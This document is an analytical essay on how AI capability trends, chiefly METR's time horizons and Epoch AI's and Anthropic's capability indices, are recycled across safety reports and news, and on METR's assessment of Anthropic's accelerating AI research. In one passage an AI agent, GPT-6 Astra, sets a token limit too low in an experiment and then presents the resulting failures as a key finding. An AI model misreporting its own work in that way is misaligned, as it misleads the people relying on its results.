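AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 put two institutes' names on one measurement. Reports that survey other people's research can have a similar effect on a larger scale, because each restates existing findings under a new title. The International AI Safety Report takes its figures on AI progress mainly from METR, Epoch AI and the companies that develop the models. Newspapers and governments then quote some of these figures as the report's own findings.

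### Where the International AI Safety Report gets its trends

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), covers evidence published before December 2025. The panel also publishes shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in October 2025 and covers capabilities. The second, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came out a month later and covers safeguards and risk management.

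The table lists the main capability trends in the October update and the 2026 edition.

| Trend | Published | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon rose from 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year | October 2025 | METR |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 41% to over 60% | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from under 5% to about 26% | October 2025 | Scale AI, a data company |
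| 80% time horizon reached about 30 minutes, doubling every seven months | February 2026 | METR |
| Scores on SWE-bench Verified, MATH, FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond | February 2026 | Epoch AI |
| ECI scores of the best open and closed models | February 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Scores on four cybersecurity benchmarks | February 2026 | Four research papers |
| Scores on biology and chemistry tests, relative to experts | February 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
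| Accuracy on short factual questions | February 2026 | A public leaderboard |

The panel ran none of these tests. Its closest thing to an original result is the cybersecurity chart, which its writers compiled from the four papers. One of the benchmarks in the chart, HonestCyberEval, comes from a paper by Ristea and Mavroudis, and Vasilios Mavroudis also helped write the report. Another, Cybench, is part of the Lyptus study of cyber time horizons, so the chart and that study share tasks.

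The 2026 edition also includes forecasts that the panel developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future events. The experts gave even odds that models would solve 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. These forecasts are new, but they concern scores on a test that Epoch AI runs. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, contributed four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to acceleration.

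In the 2026 edition, three charts from two organisations track progress in general abilities or software work: METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's chart of four benchmarks and Epoch AI's ECI. The two Epoch AI charts overlap because all four benchmarks are also inputs to the ECI.

### The report's ties to AISI and Epoch AI

AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec where Bengio also works. The October update names nine AISI staff and five from Mila. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which publishes the report. Bengio has final responsibility for the content, and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations gives technical feedback.

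None of the trends in the table uses AISI's tests. AISI published its own trends report in December 2025, after the cut-off for the 2026 edition, so the panel could not have used it. Where the two reports agree about METR's time horizons, it is because both cite METR.

The report has closer ties to Epoch AI's index, the ECI. Anson Ho, first author of the paper that introduced the ECI's method, is one of the writers of the 2026 edition. His co-author Jean-Stanislas Denain commented on the October update. Their involvement makes the panel less likely to misunderstand the index, but it also makes the panel's decision to feature the ECI weaker evidence of the index's quality than the same decision by an unconnected panel.

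### One METR paper under several descriptions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the METR paper by Kwa and colleagues in at least ten places, usually by number. It describes the source variously as "researchers", "large-scale evaluations" and "one study", so only a reader who checks the reference numbers will notice that these descriptions refer to the same paper.

The figures vary too. The 80% time horizon is 25 minutes in one passage, 30 in another and 20 to 30 in a third. The 50% horizon is "just over two hours" in one place and 2.5 hours in another. These small differences could come from rounding or from using different models, but they make one series of measurements look like several estimates that roughly agree.

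One figure doesn't fit the others. According to the passage, models that succeed on 50% of 2.5-hour tasks succeed on fewer than 25% of four-hour tasks. In METR's formula, a curve that passes through 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 2.5 hours has a slope of β = 0.54. That curve gives a success rate of about 41% at four hours and falls to 25% only at about ten hours. The lower figure may describe raw results on the few tasks that are about four hours long, but the passage doesn't give its source.

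The October update and the 2026 edition, published four months later, give very different impressions of the speed of progress. The rise from 18 minutes to two hours in the October update is 2.7 doublings. If it took a year, the horizon doubled every 4.4 months, compared with seven months in the 2026 edition. The seven months come from the trend since 2019, while the October figures cover only the latest part of it. Someone who compared the two documents without knowing this could conclude that progress had slowed. The caption to METR's chart in the 2026 edition adds to the confusion by applying the seven months to "recent years".

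The panel's projections for software tasks also use METR's trend, so they can't corroborate it. If an 80% horizon of 30 minutes doubles every seven months, it reaches about five and a half hours after two years and 58 hours after four. The panel therefore projects tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Later measurements can test this forecast. By November 2026, the best models METR had measured had a 50% horizon of about a working week. If 80% horizons were still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, they had reached roughly eight hours, a year ahead of the projection.

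### From METR's tests to the news

METR's time horizons reach the public by several routes, including Epoch AI, which republishes the results from METR's data without adding any of its own. Epoch's page first describes a model's horizon as the longest task the model can complete, then gives the correct definition. The first description could mislead readers, because a model with a two-hour horizon fails many shorter tasks and completes some longer ones.

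In a single report, AISI used METR's time horizons to calculate the lag between open and closed models, cited METR on other fields, and applied METR's method to its own cyber tasks. Only the cyber trend is a new measurement, but all three appear under AISI's name.

The international panel cited METR's results without recalculating them. In the October update, it added that "some data" suggested similar rates of improvement in computer use and self-driving. If those data came from METR's comparison across domains, the panel did not mention that self-driving was the clearest exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

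The press release for the 2026 edition states that leading systems can complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". The sentence gives no success rate. It is compatible with a 50% horizon of more than two hours, but at 80% reliability the figure in the report is half an hour. The Australian news agency AAP carried the release as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and Vietnam Investment Review repeated the sentence about software tasks word for word.

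Other outlets attributed the findings to the panel itself. In heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, "the scientists" report the greatest progress in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous operation. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* quotes the report's statement that the time horizons "on which agents can autonomously operate" are growing rapidly. That wording suggests that agents are working unaided for longer, but METR's time horizon does not measure how long agents work unaided.

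The next table lists what each publisher did with METR's results.

| Publisher | Figure or claim | What the publisher did |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Horizon doubles every 207 days | Collected new data |
| Epoch AI | METR's horizons | Copied them |
| AISI | Open models lag by up to eight months | Recalculated from METR's horizons |
| International panel, October 2025 | From 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year | Cited them |
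| International panel, February 2026 | 30 minutes at 80%, doubling every seven months | Cited them and projected the trend to 2030 |
| AAP | Some tasks of "multiple hours" | Carried the panel's press release |
| Vietnam Investment Review | Some tasks of "multiple hours" | Copied the press release |

These publications branch out from METR rather than forming a single chain. The panel cites METR's paper directly, and AISI worked from METR's results, so an error in Epoch AI's copy would probably not have affected either of them. An error in METR's runs or human times would have affected all of them.

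The seven rows that report fast growth in METR's time horizon effectively rely on one data series, so they are not seven separate confirmations. Adding AISI's cyber trend would raise the effective number of series above one.

### When one synthesis cites another

Policy documents can repeat findings that a report has already gathered from other sources. *International AI safety report 2026*, a page by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), repeats the report's finding that AI capabilities have continued to improve. It also describes the report as a synthesis of scientific evidence, so a careful reader knows to look for the original measurements. The page is dated February 2025, a year before the edition it describes came out, which could make the findings look older than they are.

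*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the international report in the same footnote as a July 2026 preliminary report from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Citing both is reasonable, since two panels can reach different judgements about the same research. But if both panels endorsed METR's trend after reading the same paper, the footnote would cite two expert opinions based on one measurement. Readers have to check what each panel cites for a claim to know how many measurements support it.

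AISI's trends report also uses other organizations' data, although most of its results come from its own tests. For a chart of how persuasive models are, AISI collected data from human participants but used Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power used to train some of the models. An error in those estimates could change the measured relation between computing power and persuasiveness, even if AISI measured persuasiveness perfectly.

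### What the panel's judgement adds

The panel's report is useful because it assesses research. The panel warns that METR's tasks lack many features of real software work, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others, and that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many workplaces. It also describes its report as one of several "static snapshots" of a fast-moving field.

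They also cite less favourable evidence alongside the benchmark trends, such as a METR trial in which 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools. The trial used different data and a different design from METR's time horizons, so it is a separate piece of evidence despite coming from the same organisation.

When an expert panel features METR's measurement prominently, readers learn something about its reliability, but they get no new observation of how fast AI is improving. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the measurement is sound. The panel would feature it 90% of the time if it were sound, and 60% of the time even if it had a serious flaw, because few alternatives exist. Seeing it featured should then raise the reader's confidence to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.18), or about 78%.

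The panel's experts can judge whether METR's method makes sense and whether METR's conclusions follow from its data. But they would struggle to find a broken task, because METR keeps most of its tasks private.

A summary can also differ from its source even when the underlying data are correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states in the caption to its ECI chart that the best open models lag about a year behind closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI had used the same index to estimate an average lag of three months. The two figures may rely on different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up, but the caption doesn't explain how the panel reached its figure. Readers could mistake these two estimates from one index for conflicting measurements.

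### Labels that keep the source visible

In its summary, AISI puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months "according to external data", which makes clear that the estimate didn't come from AISI's own tests. Later in the report, AISI names the two sources, gives the version of the Artificial Analysis index and lists METR's three task collections. The summary would be even clearer if it named METR, because people who read only the summary can't tell that the eight-month figure comes from the same data as METR's chart.

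AISI is less careful with another figure. The summary states that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months", but the chart's caption makes clear that this refers to the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. The summary also gives the lag on METR's tasks as eight months. A reader could easily confuse the two figures, although the first comes from AISI's tests and the second from METR's.

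The international panel marks a reference with an asterisk if an AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. The asterisks help readers notice when developers are reporting on their own models, as in the biology and chemistry chart. They don't mark weaker ties to companies. For example, the reference for the ECI chart has no asterisk, although Google DeepMind had a part in the paper behind the ECI. The asterisks also don't show when two references share data.

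Bengio and colleagues make a general remark about the shortcomings of evaluations, citing an analysis which found that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are probably wrong. Later in the same paragraph, they give the best models' score on the exam, 26%, without mentioning the faulty answers.

A complete label for a time horizon would name the organisation that ran the tests, the task suite, the success rate and the period. An example is "METR found that the length of software task AI completes half the time doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, on its TH1 suite." A journalist could shorten this to "according to METR" and still prevent most double counting. Naming the suite and the period matters more as the figures age. By the time the 2026 edition came out in February, METR had replaced TH1 with a new suite, on which its trend since 2023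 had a doubling time of 4.3 months.

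## Anthropic's internal index and METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also published a finding that relies mainly on another organisation's measurements. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main evidence it could publish was the slope of an index that Anthropic calculates with Epoch AI's method and some of Epoch AI's data.

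### How Anthropic adapted the ECI

Anthropic introduced its internal index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic started from Epoch AI's implementation of the ECI and fitted it to Epoch AI's public data combined with its own internal results. At the time, the index covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

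Only a few models and tests connect the two halves of the data, so Anthropic warns that its scores are "not directly comparable to public ECI scores". Outsiders can apply the method to public results, but they can't reproduce the AECI without the internal benchmarks.

The AECI trend probably depends less on Epoch AI's data than one might expect from the 300 models. Most of those models come from other developers, and their results mainly help estimate how hard the public benchmarks are. Anthropic draws its trend line through only its own models, whose scores presumably depend mostly on the internal benchmarks. A few wrong scores in Epoch AI's database would therefore change the trend little, but a fault in the IRT formula would affect both indices.

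### The slope and Anthropic's safety threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Anthropic meets this threshold if its progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

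Anthropic uses the slope of the AECI to rule this out. If its models' general capabilities have not been improving faster than before, AI cannot have sped up their improvement. If they have, Anthropic has to investigate the cause.

To measure a speed-up, Anthropic uses each model's score at its best settings and drops any model that did not set a new record. It then fits one line before a chosen model and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. This ratio doesn't depend on how much one point on the scale represents, so it can be compared with a ratio from the ECI even though the scores themselves can't. The table gives the slopes for Mythos Preview, as summarised on the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

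| Model at which the line bends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio comes from a single step, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The two models appeared about two months apart, so a slope of 67.4 points a year means a gain of about 11 points. If Mythos Preview's score were 3 points too high, the corrected slope would be about 49 and the ratio 3.1. An error of that size is possible, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and the margin of error on its score was large.

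Anthropic found the ratio fairly stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models. It still named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

Anthropic reported a ratio of about 1.7 in a later system card for one of its Haiku models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic still reports on the index, including in its November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

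### What METR examined and what it calculated

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment in detail. METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

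Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR saw employee surveys but lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The interviews were therefore METR's own work, while the benchmark scores and company records came from Anthropic.

METR found that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Growth in Epoch AI's index also sped up by a factor of 1.9, but this happened in April 2024, about when METR's baseline period begins, so the two figures describe different speed-ups and don't confirm each other.

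METR's calculation includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz says they raise the ratio from 1.7 to 1.9, and argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview. The unreleased models are new evidence, but mixing them with released ones can inflate the ratio if the dates aren't comparable. If progress is steady, but older models are dated by release and the newest is dated two months before its release, the last year on the chart contains fourteen months of progress. A true ratio of 1.0 then appears as about 1.2. Using the date Anthropic finished each model would avoid this.

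When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, just outside the interval for Anthropic's models alone. METR said that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The fall matters because this version gives more weight to models that Anthropic did not build.

METR also had a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

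| Speed-up | Calculated by | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| 1.86 to 4.28 | Anthropic, April 2026 | AECI |
| About 1.7 | Anthropic, later system card | AECI |
| 1.97 | METR | A leading indicator in Anthropic's private report |
| 1.9 | METR | AECI, including unreleased models |
| 1.4 | METR | Models from all developers |
| About 2 | METR's overall judgement | AECI and redacted evidence |

Every figure in the table relies at least partly on Anthropic's data. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure for its overall judgement were closer to 1.3 or 3.

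### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR disclosed that Anthropic used this right to remove "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

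Despite the redactions, readers can see the AECI's growth, which supports METR's conclusion that progress sped up. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for guessing that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the public version.

In April, Anthropic had reached a different conclusion about an earlier period, attributing the bend before Mythos Preview to human research. It relied mainly on interviews with the people involved, and called this the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". The two conclusions are compatible, since METR also thought that factors other than AI had influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but the public can't check either explanation.

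METR has disagreed with Anthropic before, which makes its judgement more informative. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion of very low risk. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because of results from its own evaluations. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

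There are also reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it future access to companies. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions.

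### Employees' estimates as a cross-check

Cotra compared the doubling with the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in their own work. To double overall progress, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra assumed that improvements in algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast, and that labour and computing power matter about equally in finding them. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). Cotra raised the figure to about ten to allow for new ideas becoming harder to find. Staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra found surprisingly close.

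This agreement depends heavily on the assumptions. In April, Anthropic's staff had reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold, and Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. By that estimate, a twelvefold gain falls well short of doubling progress. In its May review, METR also mentioned its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The staff estimates are a different kind of evidence from benchmark scores, but they only weakly support a factor of two.

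### Barry's conversion into time horizons

Alexander Barry tried to turn the AECI into METR's unit. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Barry read the scores off Anthropic's chart and fitted the line

log₂(time horizon) = a + b × AECI

to models whose horizons METR had published. The line then gave predictions for two newer models. Barry predicted a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, with 80% horizons of 2.6 and 5.5 hours.

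As with the ECI, these predictions can't confirm METR's hours, because a and b come from METR's results. Any error in METR's human times would carry over into the predictions, so they would match METR's later measurements just as well as if the times were correct.

A match could still be informative, because the prediction would fail if Anthropic's internal benchmarks and METR's tasks gave different estimates of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of earlier Claude models. So far the test has little power, because TH1.1's tasks are too short to measure a horizon of 40 hours. METR's wide interval for an early version of Mythos Preview includes both Barry's prediction and the 17 hours implied by steady growth from Opus 4.6. Barry pointed out that the 80% horizons should still be measurable, so they would make a better comparison.

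Barry also found that, in its first chart, Anthropic had set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points, when it should have used the original version. Anthropic corrected this in the card for Opus 4.7. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio of two slopes or the horizons predicted from a refitted line, but it would mislead anyone who compared AECI and ECI scores directly.

### Where new information enters the loop

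Anthropic used Epoch AI's method and data in its index, and METR used that index in its assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic in turn cited METR's external testing in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as consistent with its own assessment. But METR (2026) had based its work on Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR added a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. The two assessments therefore agree partly because both rely on Anthropic's evidence.

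Three months earlier, in June, METR had relied more on its own tests. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received only a little extra information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). Those tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. As evaluators run out of hard tasks, developers' internal results become more useful to them, and the evaluators' conclusions become less independent.

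Anthropic's runs on its internal benchmarks add the most new data. Adopting Epoch AI's method and recalculating the slope add none, although METR's recalculation showed how much the result depends on the analysis. METR's interviews and its inspection of confidential records add a different kind of evidence, but readers see only METR's conclusions from most of it. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up (1.7) and METR's (1.9) come from nearly the same scores. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the two estimates together carry about as much information as 1.05 independent ones.

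News reports can hide this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group". That is a fair description of METR, but readers could assume from it that METR had also tested the models itself.

An outside group could check the index by running a sample of Anthropic's internal benchmarks on models from OpenAI and Google. That would show whether these tests favour Claude models, and it would strengthen the thin connection between Anthropic's data and Epoch AI's.

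## What new tasks and different kinds of measurement show

Evaluators can also check the main series with tasks and methods that those series don't use. Epoch AI has graded models on its own employees' work, METR's staff have judged work that no program can score, AISI has built simulated company networks, and METR has timed software developers with and without AI. Most of the results indicate that models are improving, but several put current abilities well below what the benchmarks suggest. Evaluators haven't repeated most of these tests often enough to estimate a growth rate.

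### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Anson Ho, the first author of the paper behind the ECI, began this line of work by trying to automate his own job. He picked three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done and had the best AI agents of the time attempt them. He judged the results subjectively and found that the agents failed all three.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger version in October. Its tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, require models to gather context and use tools. The graders check the output against the requirements that Epoch AI's employees must meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

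That score doesn't mean the models can do 65% of the job, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run would have missed the mistake.

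*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

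If the two rounds are comparable, Fable gained 17 points between versions and Astra gained none. But Epoch AI changes the test as models improve. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. Removing a solved task lowers a model's average, for example from 71% to 65% if the model scores 100% on that task and 65% on the five others. A model could therefore improve over several rounds while its score stays flat.

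The staff-work test doesn't use the ECI's benchmark questions or their automatic scoring, but it covers many of the same models. Epoch AI chose the tasks, set the standard, and lists the test among its own benchmarks. If it added the results to the ECI, as it did with METR's horizons, the two measures would no longer be separate.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Hand grading avoids this problem, but it is expensive. Evaluators who use models to grade open-ended work could all introduce the same error.

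### How one index can hide a 17-point gap

Under the ECI's formula, two models with the same ECI score should do equally well on every benchmark, apart from noise. A difference in general ability could explain scores of 65% and 82% on the staff-work test if Fable 5.2 were far enough ahead on the ECI. It would need a lead of about 11 points if the test separated models as gradually as WeirdML does, or about 4 points if it separated them as sharply as ARC-AGI does. At 14 points a year, those leads represent roughly nine and a half and three and a half months of progress. Since the two models are roughly tied on the ECI, the gap can only count as noise under the formula.

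The gap could also be a real difference in skills that cancels out in the index. Suppose an index gives equal weight to mathematics and office work. A model that is 10 points ahead of its competitor in mathematics and 10 points behind in office work ties with it on the index, but a test of office work alone shows the 10-point difference.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from slightly earlier versions of the two models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the ECI, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. Anyone who chose a model for programming by its overall score would have picked the weaker one. This difference in skills can't fully explain the November result, though, because the same two models had tied on Epoch AI's staff work in October.

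The research firm SemiAnalysis released another broad test, GDPx, in November. It made the test's 206 tasks with 14 specialised data companies, covering eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. This weakness therefore appears in measurements by two organisations, although they tested different versions of Astra.

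The overall rankings conflict, perhaps because SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI tested models on different work. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the strongest models to be most valuable, and left out others such as government and real estate. Epoch AI chose work that its own staff do. Neither selection represents the whole economy, so neither ranking shows which model is better at work in general.

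### Work that METR's staff had to judge

METR's time horizons rely mostly on automatic scoring. In the November update that introduced TH2, Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. METR's employees didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another task, the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

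The same article reports that models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago performance was "clearly below the bar". METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but both findings can be true if the bar is lower than practical usefulness. For example, a design could be competent and still add nothing to the tests METR already has.

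A change from one verbal grade to another shows the direction of progress but can't be converted into a doubling time. The result on philosophical arguments is even less informative about speed, because it compares models with people at only one date.

Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to spend time on every result, so there will be few results, and the experts' standards may change. If METR's researchers became stricter after reading a year's worth of AI proposals, progress would look slower than it was. They could guard against this by grading old and new proposals together without knowing which model produced them.

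These tasks don't depend on human completion times, so an error in METR's timing procedure can't affect them. They can therefore help show whether progress on checkable work carries over to other work. So far, it seems to carry over only partly.

Automatic scoring can also be too generous in programming. In March 2026 METR found that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench would not be merged into the software they were meant to fix. A benchmark that records only passes can't show whether the share of acceptable changes is rising as fast as the share that pass. It could be, so METR's finding doesn't show that progress is slow.

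### AISI's simulated company networks

AISI's short hacking tasks are now too easy to separate the strongest models. AISI also has two simulated networks of small companies, in which a model starts with some access and must carry out a long attack. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed one network, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the other, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

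These results are consistent with near-perfect scores on the short tasks, because small failure rates add up over a long attack. A model that succeeds 95% of the time at each of ten stages completes the attack about 60% of the time, but at 89% per stage it completes only about 31%. Such a difference would be hard to detect with a suite of short tasks that a model nearly always solves.

By the same arithmetic, a model's first completed attack is weak evidence of a sudden jump in ability. A model with an 80% chance of success at each stage completes 11% of attacks, so it could easily fail ten attempts in a row. Steady improvement at each stage would then look like a sudden jump when the model first completed an attack.

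Ten attempts also give imprecise rates. The 95% interval for 6 successes in 10 runs from about 26% to 88%. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as 6 to 3 would occur about 37% of the time. The results show that both models can sometimes complete long attacks, but not which is better at it.

The networks are a partial check on AISI's cyber trend. They aren't subject to the low token limit for the short tasks, and AISI leaves them out of its time horizon because it has only two. But AISI built both kinds of test, and both measure hacking, where a program can usually check whether an attempt succeeded. Neither network has active defenders, so the completion rates don't show how well the models would do against a company that was trying to stop them.

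### METR's trials of software developers

METR's trials with software developers differ more from the benchmarks because they measure people's speed rather than what a model can do alone. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each job and compared how long the jobs took. The 19% slowdown cited in the International AI Safety Report comes from early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially.

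METR also concluded that the design had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain jobs out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than in the raw data. Suppose a developer's jobs all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the time overall. If the developer withholds half of the jobs that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 17%.

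Many developers also now run several AI agents at once. A developer supervising three jobs might finish each one two hours after starting it, and all three within two and a half hours. Recording two hours per job would hide most of the gain, since the developer spent an average of only 50 minutes on each.

In November, METR piloted a study design that avoids the problem of withheld jobs by giving every participant the same job. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

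The figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. It also depends on how quickly progress slows. If the people using Opus 4.6 had made nearly all their progress by the fifth hour, a slightly better model could appear to save three hours. The pilot still tests work that can be checked automatically, since a computer can measure how fast a script runs.

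Neither design uses the main series' task suites or converts task difficulty into human time. However, METR ran both. People's skill with AI tools can also change along with the models, so part of the shift from slowdown to speed-up could come from developers learning to use the tools better.

### Evidence from inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure how often their agents succeed at work that employees give them. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI was assessing its own models, but the tasks came from its staff's work rather than a public benchmark.

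Converting this rise into a doubling time requires a slope β taken from other data, as in METR's comparison across domains. The doubling time is 4 months with METR's average β of about 0.6, which appears to confirm METR's trend, but 8 months with a β of 1.2. Even without that conversion, the doubling of the success rate is useful evidence, provided that employees kept giving the agents similar work.

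A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of just under three hours, much shorter than the horizon of about a working week that METR reported for the best models in November. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success. For the same models, horizons extrapolated from the ECI and METR's results were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

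Those two ratios are not independent, because Naam used the same kind of extrapolation for both. If the extrapolations were double what they should be, both ratios would be too. A 33-fold gap is also only about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate, so agents' performance on internal work could be far behind their performance on benchmarks and still improve just as fast. Naam argues that it is improving more slowly, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much less from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. But four months is a short period, and employees may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would slow the measured growth.

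### Sorting the results

The table sorts the results by the broadest conclusion they reasonably support. "Checkable" means that a program can score the work.

| Evidence | Comparison over time | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| METR's developer trials | From slowdown to probable speed-up | Fast progress, rate unknown |
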